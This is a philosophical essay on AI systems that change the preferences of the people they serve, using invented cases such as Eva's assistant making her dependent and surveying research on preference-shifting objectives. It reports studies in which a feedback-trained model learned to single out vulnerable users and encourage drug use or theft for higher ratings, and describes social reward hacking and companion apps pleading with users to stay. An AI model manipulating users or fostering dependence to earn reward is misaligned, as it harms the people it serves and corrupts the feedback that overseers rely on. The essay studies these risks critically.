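The numbers in this example are invented. Each day Eva's assistant can help her do things herself, do them for her, or leave her alone. The value of each action to her depends on whether she is independent or dependent that day.

| | Supporting her | Taking over | Leaving her alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to independent Eva | +5 | −2 | 0 |
| Worth to dependent Eva | −5 | +8 | 0 |

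Taking over makes her dependent the next day. Supporting her or leaving her alone makes her independent the next day. She starts out independent.

If we score each day by the preferences she has that day, always supporting her yields a total of $5H$ over $H$ days. Always taking over yields −2 on the first day and 8 on each later day, for a total of $8H - 10$.

| Days | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
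| Always support | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Always take over | −2 | 6 | 14 | 22 | 30 |

If the assistant takes over, it scores 7 points less on the first day (−2 instead of 5) but 3 points more on every day after that, so its total is higher from the fourth day on. With a horizon of four days or more, no mixture of actions scores higher than always taking over. Since Eva would have stayed independent if left alone, this objective creates an influence incentive.

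Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the AI can give the person a higher average reward after the change than without it, changing her is optimal over a long enough horizon. Eva's dependence can be undone, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to her, but the reasoning is the same.

The assistant's incentive to make Eva dependent rests entirely on how we compare dependent Eva's ratings with independent Eva's, which we can't infer from her choices. Suppose we subtract 4 from all of dependent Eva's ratings, so that taking over is worth 4 instead of 8. She would make the same choices, but always taking over would now yield $4H - 6$, which never catches up with $5H$. A defender of this way of scoring might say that the assistant is right to make Eva dependent because she then has better days, but that assumes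 we can compare an 8 from dependent Eva with a 5 from independent Eva.

The same problem can lead a system to do something the person never wants. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before being influenced. Afterwards she rates them at 25 and 20, so she still prefers inaction. Yet over ten steps, a system that never influences her collects 50 points, while one that influences her for nine steps and then stops collects 185.

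Independent Eva couldn't protect herself just by reporting a stronger objection. If she rated being taken over at −200, dependent Eva could raise her own rating in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

### Scoring by her first or last preferences

Scoring all five days by Eva's initial preferences seems to solve the problem. Supporting her is then worth 25 and taking over is worth −10, so the assistant supports her.

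But suppose Eva is already dependent when the assistant arrives. By her initial preferences, supporting her for five days is now worth −25 and taking over is worth 40, so the assistant takes over and keeps her dependent. If she somehow became independent, it would take over again, even though she would now object. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Eva for her preferences again every month might not help, because if the assistant has kept her dependent, she will say she wants to be looked after. Her preference never changes in this case, but the assistant is still influencing her, since she would have become independent if it had left her alone.

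An AI that acts on a person's initial preferences can also lead the person to abandon them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The AI encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, valuing it at −10 per step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

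Scoring by final preferences has a different fault. If the assistant supports Eva for five days, she ends up independent and rates the five days at 25. If it takes over, she ends up dependent and rates them at 40. Taking over scores higher even with a horizon of one day, by 8 to 5, because the action produces the preferences used to score it.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI system might have when preferences can change. The table also shows what Eva's assistant would do over five days under each objective if Eva starts out independent.

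| Objective | How it scores a policy | What Eva's assistant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her preferences at each step | Takes over | Often makes it worth changing her |
| Final reward | By her preferences at the end | Takes over | Ignores what she wanted before the change |
| Initial reward | By her preferences at the start | Supports her | Can lock her in, influence her anyway, or leave her miserable |
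| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had at each step without the AI | Supports her | Gives up on helping her improve on those preferences, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her preferences at each step, allowing only policies that leave her preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Supports her | Rules out good influence too, and may leave little except inaction |
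| Myopic reward | By her present preferences, ignoring all later steps | Supports her | Can still influence her, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that someone has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to make the choice, and following it can still change her |
| ParetoUD | By comparison with inaction, according to every set of preferences she could come to have | Mixes support and taking over | Often permits nothing except inaction |

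Some of these objectives resemble existing methods, though Carroll and colleagues stress that the matches are rough. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to final reward when people judge answers after reading them, because by then an answer may have flattered or misled the reader.

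Natural shifts and constrained real-time reward do well here because Eva stays independent if left alone. If she would have drifted into dependence on her own, the assistant would take over from the second day under natural shifts reward. Under constrained real-time reward, it could not act to keep her independent, because that would change how her preferences developed.

### A test that every set of preferences must pass

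ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to avoid deciding which preferences are the right ones. It requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name), meaning that every reward function the person could come to have rates the policy at least as high as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it discards any that could be improved according to one reward function without becoming worse according to any other.

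Leaving Eva alone is worth 0 to her whether she is independent or dependent. If the assistant takes over on $k$ of the five days and supports her on the rest, the five days are worth $25 - 7k$ by her independent preferences and $13k - 25$ by her dependent ones.

| Days of taking over | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By independent preferences | 25 | 18 | 11 | 4 | −3 | −10 |
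| By dependent preferences | −25 | −12 | 1 | 14 | 27 | 40 |

Of the policies that fill all five days, only two pass: three days of support with two of taking over, and two days of support with three of taking over. Independent Eva would prefer more support and dependent Eva would prefer less, and nothing in the test favours either policy. (Some policies that leave her alone for part of the time also pass. Two days of support, two of taking over and one of leaving her alone are worth 6 by both sets of preferences.)

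The order of the days doesn't affect the result either. Eva ends up dependent if the assistant supports her for three days and then takes over for two, but independent if it takes over first. Both orders give 11 and 1, although whether she ends up dependent or independent may matter more than anything else about the week.

More strangely, always supporting Eva fails the test because she would rate it at −25 if she had dependent preferences. Yet she would have those preferences only if the assistant created them, which it would not do if it always supported her.

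The test works better when a person's possible selves agree about something. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each possible future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both would think staying undecided was worse. The AI may therefore encourage either career. But for Bob, only inaction passes the test, because his original preferences rate any conspiracy content as worse than being left alone.

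### Why planning less far ahead is no general cure

If Eva's assistant planned over a horizon of three days, it would support her, because that would yield 15 points and taking over would yield 14. A shorter horizon can also rule out kinds of influence that take many steps. It might therefore seem safest to make AI systems plan only for the present.

This doesn't help if Eva is already dependent. An assistant that considers only today would still take over, since 8 is greater than −5, and she would remain dependent tomorrow.

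An assistant with a short horizon can also miss the later downsides of its influence. Suppose independent Eva enjoys her first day of being looked after as a holiday and rates it at 6, but the novelty wears off and dependent Eva rates it at 3. An assistant that considers only today's rating will take over on the first day, because 6 beats 5, and continue because 3 beats −5. If it planned at least two days ahead and made a new plan each morning, it would support her instead. Clickbait similarly wins a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube tried longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn how to addict people.

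It can be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. A system that picks one video at a time may choose each by predicting how long the user will keep watching afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, repeatedly retraining such a system on the results of its own choices produces the same policy as far-sighted training. An assistant that chose each day's action by its predicted effect on whether Eva renews her subscription would have the same problem.

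*MONA* (2025) proposes training a system to maximise only the reward for its next action, with that reward reflecting an overseer's judgment of where the action is likely to lead. The overseer doesn't base this judgment on what happened after similar actions, so the system can't learn by trial and error that making someone dependent brings more reward later. In Eva's case, the overseer could, on the first day, give the system a low score for taking over. But the overseer would have to decide that her becoming dependent was a bad outcome, and the method doesn't settle whether it is.

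### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues argue that the structure of the problem may not determine the correct choice. They compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and is glad of the nudges, even those she will get when she is tired again. Her case has exactly the same states, actions and rewards as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy content. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might be happy for it to nudge Diana. If they are right about both, no objective based only on states, actions and rewards can get both cases right.

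Eva's numbers also fit a more cheerful case. Suppose her sister has an assistant that can get her out of bed for a run. While she is unfit, a run is worth −2 to her and a lie-in +5. Once she is in the habit of running, a run is worth +8 and a lie-in −5. If she asked the assistant to get her into running, few people would object when it did.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on the model leaving out facts that might distinguish the two sisters, but they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant and turn it into numbers. Treating Eva's preferences as another fact about the world, and using one reward function that takes them into account, doesn't help either, because someone still has to decide which of her preferences to use to score each day.

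The missing facts would include how the change came about, which mattered to Elster and Colburn in the fox's case and to Keswani and colleagues in the kidney study. The model also leaves out people's attitudes to being changed. Eva might be content with either way of life but strongly object to her assistant moving her from one to the other. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models should let people express such preferences directly.

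They conclude that developers must either be very cautious, and risk building systems that do little, or judge for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without a general theory of how to do it.

### From incentives to behaviour

A system with an influence incentive would do best by influencing people, but it may not learn to do so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small language model would learn to manipulate people for good ratings. They repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses from simulated users. In conversations that resembled therapy, some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging things like drug use or theft. Even when only 2% of users did so,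 the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

The researchers gave the vulnerable users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and gave the other users backgrounds that suggested they could make their own decisions. So if a developer tested such a system only on independent people, it might appear quite safe.

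This is good evidence that training can teach a model to exploit dependent users, but weaker evidence that it would make people dependent. The users were language models that the researchers had set up to reward harmful advice. The therapy conversations lasted only one exchange, so the model had no chance to change anyone's preferences and then benefit. In another setting, the chatbot learned to play down the risks of something harmful so that undecided users would try it, enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly. That is closer to what happened to Eva, though Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

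Their remedies only partly worked. Adding safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Developers have also trained models on real users' reactions. According to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), Han and colleagues did this in 2025 and reported better results with live users, but also pressure on the model to exploit the reward. The paper proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, so that developers can penalise worrying behaviours. Eva's developers could, for instance, penalise the assistant if she did less and less for herself.

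### How easily could Eva change back?

Eva's preferences change overnight, which keeps the arithmetic simple but isn't realistic. Even brief help may have some effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which people who lost access to an AI after 10 to 15 minutes gave up more often than people who had never used it. But the experiments measured people's persistence and performance, not their preferences.

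Other models suggest that Eva's return to independence could be much slower. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models reliance and skill as affecting each other over time, and proves that AI help can improve someone's performance at first but eventually leave it worse than if she had never used AI. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) predicts that once a person's ability is close to zero, recovery becomes prohibitively slow. It also predicts that people keep most of their ability if they do 20% of their tasks without AI. These predictions come from equations and concern abilities rather than preferences.

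A slow recovery would make it harder to correct a mistake. In the example, dependent Eva goes through only one day of support, worth −5, before she is independent and glad of it. If recovery took thirty days, her dependent self would rate that month at −150. If developers had made her dependent by accident and went by her current ratings, they would then have a strong reason to leave her dependent.

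### Limits on how an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build directly on the model of changing reward functions. They think ParetoUD is too conservative, because inaction always passes and would often be the recommendation. In their view, influence on people's preferences is natural and unavoidable, so an AI system should try to improve people's well-being while staying within limits on how it changes them. They propose five limits:

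- **Inner coherence.** The system shouldn't create lasting conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
- **Bounded influence.** The system shouldn't shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate where they affect what she wants.
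- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement doesn't protect Eva, because Kanwal and Tran measure it by the preferences she has at the end. If the assistant always takes over, Eva becomes dependent, looks back on the week and approves. Inner coherence may not help much either, because an assistant that changed her values along with her daily wants would leave her with no inner conflict.

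Bounded influence offers more protection because it limits how far the assistant can move Eva from how she would be if left alone. Suppose we count a distance of 1 for each day on which she is dependent but would otherwise have been independent. If the assistant always takes over for five days, the total is 4, since she is still independent on the first day. A limit of 1 would stop the assistant from keeping her dependent for more than a day. The result depends heavily on the baseline, though. Ana had already lost interest in running a business because of the town's rule, so a limit on changing her preferences could stop an AI from helping her recover that interest. Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction.

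Under epistemic integrity, the assistant could not let Eva keep believing she could manage alone if she no longer could. Empowerment would give it a reason to help her keep her skills while it was unsure which way of life suited her. Together, the limits would probably have prevented much of what happened to her. But Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure influence, how much to allow and what to compare it with. They agree with Carroll and colleagues that someone has to judge which changes are improvements.

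### Eva's assistant

The numbers don't include the reasons to criticise Eva's assistant. Eva didn't ask it to make her want more care, and it did so because its training rewarded the change, whether or not the change was good for her. Her sister asked to become a runner, so there is no similar complaint about the sister's assistant.

Most of the blame belongs to the developers, who chose what to reward. They can't cite Eva's high ratings as proof that the assistant served her well, because their training would have tended to produce those ratings even if more care was bad for her, just as the vineyard council's locked gate produced the fox's indifference. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* similarly distinguishes satisfying an induced preference from flourishing.

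While Eva was independent, the assistant should have supported her. She wanted support at the time, and would have opposed it only if the assistant had given her different preferences. This is a moral judgment. Someone who cares only about how pleased she is each day could reject it, but they would then have to accept the assistant's decision to make her dependent.

By Colburn's criterion, the influence on Eva was covert if it worked only because she didn't know about it. The developers should therefore tell her how they trained the assistant. She may be angry and ask for her old routine back, or she may say she likes being looked after and doesn't care how it started. If she says this after doing things for herself for some time, and to a different assistant that gains nothing from her answer, it will be much better evidence of what she wants than anything she told the original assistant.

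## May an AI treat a preference for total care as authoritative?

If Eva tries doing things for herself again and still wants more care, we still have to ask what an AI should do about that preference. Her preference is authoritative if it wholly or partly determines what another agent ought to do for her. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, finds it unclear why the preferences people reveal through their choices should have any authority over AI systems. He says that satisfying these preferences may be a weak proxy for happiness or autonomy, but that people choose badly for many reasons.

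"Authority" can mean three things here, and a preference may have one kind without the others.

| Kind of authority | What the preference does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Gives others a reason to think that something is good for her | A friend always orders fish, so fish is probably a good choice when she comes to dinner |
| Permission or refusal | Allows others to do something to her or for her, or forbids it | A patient agrees to an operation or turns it down |
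| Target | Sets a goal for another agent to achieve as fully as it can | Developers train an assistant to get the highest possible ratings from her |

Suppose a man refuses to let surgeons amputate his infected foot because he thinks they are exaggerating the danger. They have seen the test results, so his refusal is almost no evidence to them about what is good for him. But if he is competent, they are still not allowed to operate. A toddler is the opposite case. When she cries for food, she is probably hungry, but her doctor may vaccinate her even if she objects.

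Respecting a refusal is also different from maximising anything, including the number of refusals respected. A good host stops pouring when a guest declines more wine, but doesn't offer unwanted things just to have more refusals to respect.

Ben's wish to stay in the town is poor evidence that total care is good for him if he can no longer compare that care with anything else. Satisfying the wish is also a poor goal for the system, because it could do so by keeping him helpless. But nobody may force him to take a cookery course, because he has a right to refuse even if he is wrong about cookery.

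His requests carry less authority than his refusals. If he asks the system to take over another task, it doesn't wrong him by agreeing, but his asking doesn't oblige it to agree. He has a claim to be fed because he can't feed himself, and he would have that claim even if he had never expressed a preference.

### An AI that only found the preference

Suppose the town replaces its system with one from another company. The new system played no part in Ben's loss of skills or in the rule that shut Ana out of business, and both of them are content when it arrives.

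The new developers didn't produce these preferences, but that doesn't make the preferences better evidence. Gabriel, citing Sen, warns that people may want less because they wrongly believe they aren't entitled to hope for more. An AI that responds only to their preferences could then act on "data that is heavily compromised and reflects entrenched discrimination". For example, if the town repealed its rule, a system that had learned that Ana wasn't interested might never mention business to her. The old rule would still be keeping her out, even though nobody had lied to her or stopped her from doing anything.

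A system that isn't responsible for Ben's dependence at first may become partly responsible for it. After it has cooked and planned for him for a few years, it is one of the reasons he can't do these things himself. Similarly, someone who buys a house with a leaking drain isn't to blame for the leak, but becomes responsible for the damage if he leaves the drain unrepaired for years.

The new company could also exploit a preference without having caused it. Suppose it charges Dev 10 a week for care and charges Ben 20 for the same service, because Dev could leave and Ben can't. Ben gladly pays, and he is better off than he would be without care. His consent permits the company to look after him. But it can charge him the extra 10 only because he is helpless, and his contentment doesn't make that price fair.

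### An AI that caused the preference

Eva's assistant raises a more serious problem, because it brought about the preference that it now satisfies. We can set out the argument against relying on such a preference as follows:

1. An agent makes someone want a service so that it can provide that service.
2. The want didn't exist beforehand, so it can't have justified creating it.
3. If nothing else justified creating it, the agent wronged her by doing so.
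4. An agent can't use one wrong step in a plan to justify the next step.
5. So the want doesn't justify the agent's plan, including the service.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which is plausible in ordinary cases. If a salesman frightens a widow with invented stories about burglars until she begs him for an alarm, her begging doesn't excuse him.

But the want may still matter afterwards. Suppose a doctor gets a patient addicted to painkillers so that she will keep coming back. She would suffer if he suddenly stopped prescribing them, so he may have to gradually reduce her doses until another doctor can take over. Her need is a good reason to keep prescribing for now, but it doesn't excuse what he did or entitle him to profit from it. Similarly, the developers of Eva's AI may have to keep looking after her for a while, but they can't use her wish for care to defend the arrangement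 as a whole.

The argument also applies only to whoever created the want. The fact that a dishonest man sold the widow her alarm doesn't entitle her neighbours to tear it off her wall. Similarly, other people should respect Eva's refusal to take a cookery course, even if her assistant taught her to refuse. A regulator could still fine the developers or make them change the training, since Eva has no right to decide how they train their product.

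Eva's developers may not have intended to make her want more care. If they could have foreseen that the training would do so, they were at least careless. If not, the third step fails, and they are more like the new company that finds Ben already dependent. In either case, her later preference can't justify their creating it, because the second step doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

### Teachers and parents

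A piano teacher who gets a child to love music and then gives her more lessons also creates a want and satisfies it. Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions shape preferences deliberately. They trace moral education to Aristotle's idea that people learn to desire the right things through practice, and note that democracies try to teach tolerance and health campaigns discourage smoking. An argument that condemned all of these practices would be too broad.

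Most teachers can justify their teaching without citing the preference it creates. On the first day of school, before any pupil enjoys reading, a teacher can explain why children need to learn to read, and her explanation would hold even for a child who never came to like books. Eva's developers would likewise have to justify making her dependent without citing how much she enjoys it now.

A teacher who convinces her pupils that they will never be able to play without her fails this test, as does a mother who raises her son to feel that he could never leave her. Teachers and parents as a group are therefore not counterexamples, but some of them are guilty of the same thing as Eva's assistant.

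The test is limited, because someone convinced that total care is good for people could say so in advance and still pass. It stops the developers from using Eva's ratings to settle whether care is good for her, but it doesn't settle the question. Even if the developers were right that care is good for her, Eva is an adult, and they could have asked her. Teachers shape children without their consent partly because a five-year-old can't give it, but an adult can give it easily, as Eva's sister did when she asked her assistant to get her into running.

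### Does creating and satisfying a preference do any good?

Eva's developers might stop appealing to her consent and claim instead that she is better off, since she now has dozens of new wishes and the assistant fulfils them all. The philosopher Christoph Fehige would deny that this does her any good. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he imagines that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. Her wish comes true, but it is hard to see what she has gained.

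On Fehige's view, which he calls antifrustrationism, a frustrated preference is bad, but a satisfied preference is no better than having no preference. We can apply this to Eva's invented ratings by counting those below zero as frustration and all others as zero. If she starts out independent, supporting her for five days scores 0 and taking over scores −2, because she dislikes the first day of being looked after. Adding up all her ratings favoured taking over, by 30 to 25, but antifrustrationism removes that reason for the assistant to make her dependent.

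However, it gives the assistant no reason to help her recover if she is already dependent, because supporting her then carries a penalty of 5 on the first day and taking over carries none.

One reply to Fehige is that developing a new interest often seems to make life better. A woman who takes up birdwatching at fifty and loves it appears to have gained something, even if she had never wanted to watch birds. Fehige could answer that she already wanted to enjoy herself and get out of the house, and birdwatching satisfies those older wishes. This is a good answer for many hobbies, and it suggests asking which of Eva's older wishes the care satisfies. If she always wanted more rest, the assistant may have done her some good, though less than its ratings suggest.

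His view also has an implication that few people can believe. If satisfied preferences add nothing, then a wonderful life with one frustrated wish is worse, as far as preferences go, than never having lived.

The most damaging objection to antifrustrationism, when applied to adaptive preferences, is that it seems to recommend sour grapes, since the fox is no longer frustrated once he stops wanting the grapes. On this view, an AI that couldn't get Ana a licence to run a business could do just as well by making her forget she had wanted one. Fehige's view therefore offers some protection against Eva's assistant but none against the process Elster described. Anyone who objects to both needs to consider more than how many preferences are satisfied or frustrated.

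### Ben asks for more

There are several proposals for what an AI should follow when it can't simply trust people's preferences. To compare them, suppose the one thing Ben still does entirely by himself is write to his brother, who lives outside the town, every other Sunday. He has begun to find this an effort, and he asks the system to write the letters from now on.

If the system follows Ben's **current preferences**, it writes them. An AI that understood his intentions as well as his literal words would make them sound like him, but it wouldn't ask whether he should give them up. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that a personalised assistant of this kind targets the preferences it currently infers, and so fails to account for how the user is changing.

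Gabriel adds that people's choices are informative only about situations they face, which leaves out rare but important ones such as emergencies. Ben has never had to choose what to do when the system breaks down, which is when he would most need a brother who still hears from him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that matching preferences can work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people know how to weigh quality against cost. That seems right for Ben's dinner, but the letters affect whom he stays close to and whether he has anywhere else to go.

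The system could follow his **informed preferences** instead, meaning what he would want if he were rational and knew the relevant facts. It might tell him that he hasn't spoken to anyone else from outside for six years, which could change his mind if he hadn't noticed. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when someone's preferences adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. Ben, like the fox, may know all the facts and no longer care.

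The system also has to decide which version of Ben to imagine, and that choice would determine the answer. Ben might want to stop if he knew the facts but still found writing hard, or continue if he had practised for a month. Averaging his preferences at different times doesn't avoid the problem, because someone would have to decide how much each period counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that averaging treats a person as a collection of moments. Carroll and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with their eight objectives.

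A system that served Ben's **objective interests** would probably encourage him to keep writing. Gabriel's examples of what contributes to well-being include health, security, education, social relationships and autonomy. He thinks people disagree less about these than about what it is rational to want, and he treats not harming people's interests as a rough condition for any acceptable AI. But because autonomy is one of these interests, a system that refused Ben's request would protect one of his interests while somewhat harming another.

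Gabriel finds this approach incomplete because it doesn't explain how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and because an act such as stealing can be in my interest even though I'm not entitled to do it. He prefers to align AI with principles that people select through a fair process, since principles can combine a person's own instructions with limits on what the AI may do. One example he gives is Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else. On that principle, the system should write the letters, unless deceiving the brother counts as harming him.

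### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI should follow norms suited to its social role. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest asking what a good assistant would do. A good assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what someone wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It understands that the values behind a request can take priority over the request. It also lets those values change, through reflection or even drift, without manipulating them.

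A good human secretary might ask Ben whether he was tired of writing or of his brother. If it was the writing, she could offer to take dictation. If he still wanted her to write the letters, she would probably do it.

A physiotherapist, however, would urge him to do as much as he could for himself, while a butler wouldn't. The town's system does the work of all three, so we can't determine from its role which norm applies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone with a stake in these norms should negotiate them. This would probably produce better norms than the developers would write alone. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a study by Bergman and colleagues in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers' own.

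Li also warns that negotiation burdens the groups affected, and that the result may depend on whether a society has institutions that help people take part. A further problem in the town is that residents who have stopped expecting to do things for themselves may ask for norms that never require them to. The negotiators should therefore include people who have left and people like Ben's brother, who will receive the letters.

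### Governing how Ben changes

Kanwal and Tran's main question is how Ben would change if the system wrote the letters for him. He may want to be free of a chore this Sunday but still think of himself as a good brother, and their limit on inner conflict would count against setting that wish against his self-image. If the system wasn't sure what he wanted, their empowerment limit would favour making the letters easier for him to write over writing them for him.

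They also stress that the way someone asks about a preference helps create it. "Shall I take these letters off your hands?" and "Do you want to stop writing to your brother?" might get different answers from Ben on the same afternoon. Developers should therefore be held responsible for how the system phrases its offers as well as what it does.

Kanwal and Tran want stricter requirements for systems that have more influence, so the town's system should face the strictest. But within those limits, it would still try to maximise its own estimate of Ben's well-being, and only the limits would protect him if that estimate were wrong.

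Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers AI advisers that help people live by their own values. Such an adviser faces what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem when a person's stated values change. It can "drop anchor" and hold the person to their original values, even if they have really changed, or "chase the horizon" and accept whatever they say they value now, even if they are only making excuses.

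Suppose Ben once told the system that he wanted to be someone who stays close to his family, and now he denies it. Lang sees three possible explanations: the system misunderstood him, his values have changed, or he still has those values but is failing to live up to them and won't admit it. If Ben says he never cared about staying close, that suggests a misunderstanding, and if he says he no longer cares, that suggests a change. But he may be insincere, or mistaken about his own past, as Ana probably is.

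Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The system would ask Ben what has changed and explain why it is sceptical, and he could challenge its reasons. It would ask for more justification if the change was sudden, large and hard to explain. It could decline to revise its picture of his values until he justified the change, but it couldn't veto his choice. So it would talk to him about the letters before writing them. This would provide the kind of information Keswani and colleagues think AI systems need, since people's reasons can reveal things that their choices don't.

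Asking for more justification when a change is sudden won't catch Ben's case, though, because he changed slowly. He gave up cooking, then managing his money, then planning his week, each for an understandable reason, and no single step would have prompted much questioning. The system would have to compare him with how he was ten years ago as well as last month.

Lang also acknowledges that an adviser may influence the values it is trying to describe. People tend to give machines more credit than they deserve, and someone who believes what an AI tells him about himself may make it come true. Lang expects isolated and impressionable users to be at higher risk, and Ben hears from almost nobody except the system and his brother.

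Lang thinks a personalised adviser can't coherently agree to become a dictator over someone who asks it to disregard his own point of view, because its purpose was to help him live by his own values. Lang compares this to Mill's argument about slavery. Handing over the letters doesn't go nearly that far, but asking the system to decide what one should care about would.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, focus more on relationships like the one between Ben and the system. **Socioaffective alignment** means aligning an AI with people's goals while accounting for how people and the AI influence each other socially and emotionally. Kirk and colleagues judge a relationship by whether it supports three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging and connection to others).

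If Ben relied on the system for his letters to his brother, he would get less practice at writing, might end up sending thoughts that weren't his own, and could lose his last close relationship outside the town. Kirk and colleagues suggest that AI systems could deliberately add some friction to keep people's abilities from declining. For instance, the system might ask Ben to write the first few lines himself before it helped with the rest.

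Kirk and colleagues also warn about "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to get short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, in ways that harm someone's long-term well-being. If training rewarded the system for time spent with Ben, it would have an incentive to let him and his brother lose touch. But they don't say how to weigh Ben's comfort now against his well-being later, and he may not want a machine to make his Sundays harder for his own good.

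### Who decides instead?

Even if Ben's preference is doubtful, that alone doesn't justify letting the system decide for him, because it may judge his good no better than he does. Mill thought this was the strongest argument against interfering in people's private lives. When the public does interfere, he wrote in *On Liberty*, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

Even a fairly accurate system could make many mistakes. Suppose 200 of the town's 1,000 residents prefer care that is bad for them. The system flags 80% of these people, but it wrongly flags 20% of the others. If it overruled everyone it flagged, it would overrule 160 people who were mistaken and 160 who weren't.

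The AI's judgement could also favour its operators' interests. If they earn more when Ben needs more care, they will welcome a system that finds his preference authentic, while operators who win contracts by making people independent may prefer one that treats every request for help as a symptom of adaptation. A resident who is wrong about his own good mainly harms himself, but a system with a mistaken standard would apply it to the whole town. If it also treated residents' objections as signs of adaptation, they would have no way to correct it.

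Mill's argument would be considerably weaker against a much more accurate AI. If the system identified 99% of the harmful preferences and wrongly suspected only 1% of the others, it would overrule 198 people who were mistaken and 8 who weren't. But the residents would have to know that the system was this accurate, and the obvious way to check would be to ask the people it had overruled, whose answers it had already judged unreliable.

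Accuracy also doesn't determine whose decision it is. The surgeons know more than the man with the infected foot, but they still may not amputate without his consent. The system therefore may not force Ben to take a course or withhold his dinner until he cooks it. He can't feed himself, so threatening to withhold food would be coercion.

This reply is weaker when the system only declines to do something extra. If it doesn't write the letters, Ben can still write them himself. But he depends on it for almost everything, so even a polite refusal may feel like an order.

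The reply also doesn't mean that the system should do whatever Ben asks. It is an argument against handing his decisions to the system, and a provider that gains from his requests and chooses how to phrase its offers already influences those decisions. Ben needs protection from that influence as well as from being overruled.

### Duties that leave the decision with Ben

**The system should disclose its influence.** For Ben, that would mean an occasional record of what he used to do for himself, what he does now, who suggested each change, and whether the operators gained from it. Any influence that remained after this disclosure would no longer be covert in Colburn's sense.

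But disclosure may not change much. Someone can know how a habit formed and still be unable to break it, and people often agree to things without reading them. The system would also be reporting on itself, so an outsider should be able to check the records behind the report.

**The operators should make sure people are able to leave.** They shouldn't let the system plead with people to stay, as Kirk and colleagues report that some Replika companions did when users wanted to delete the app. But being free to leave is no use to Ben if he would go hungry outside. He would need some money, his medical records, a place to stay, and help that he could reduce gradually.

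Keeping an exit open costs money, and residents who never leave would have to help pay for it. Building owners accept a similar cost when they install fire exits that most people will never use. The town could test its exit by checking whether people who try to leave are still managing a few months later.

The town should offer residents a chance to try life outside it. A single week would be a bad test for Ben, because he would be at his least competent and would probably hate it. He should be able to stay longer, with training and company, and come back whenever he likes.

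The town could justify the offer beforehand, without relying on what he later prefers, because he can't compare the two ways of living without trying both. That would be a good reason even if he came home early and never went again. It also answers the objection that the town would be creating a preference too, since the experience might change what he wants. He can also refuse, and the town should accept his refusal while leaving the offer open.

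**Someone other than the AI should judge how it treats him.** The judge might be an independent advocate or a panel that includes former residents, but shouldn't be anyone the operators pay or can dismiss. Another AI could help search the records, though it might share the first one's mistakes if its developers trained it similarly.

Human judges have their own prejudices, as disabled people know from long experience. So the judge should work with Ben, as Khader recommends, and rule on the system's conduct, not on whether he is living well. For example, she could decide that the system had discouraged him from taking a course and order the operators to correct this, but she should have no power to send him on the course. Residents should also be able to appeal against her decisions and replace her, so that she does not have the unchecked power that republicans call domination.

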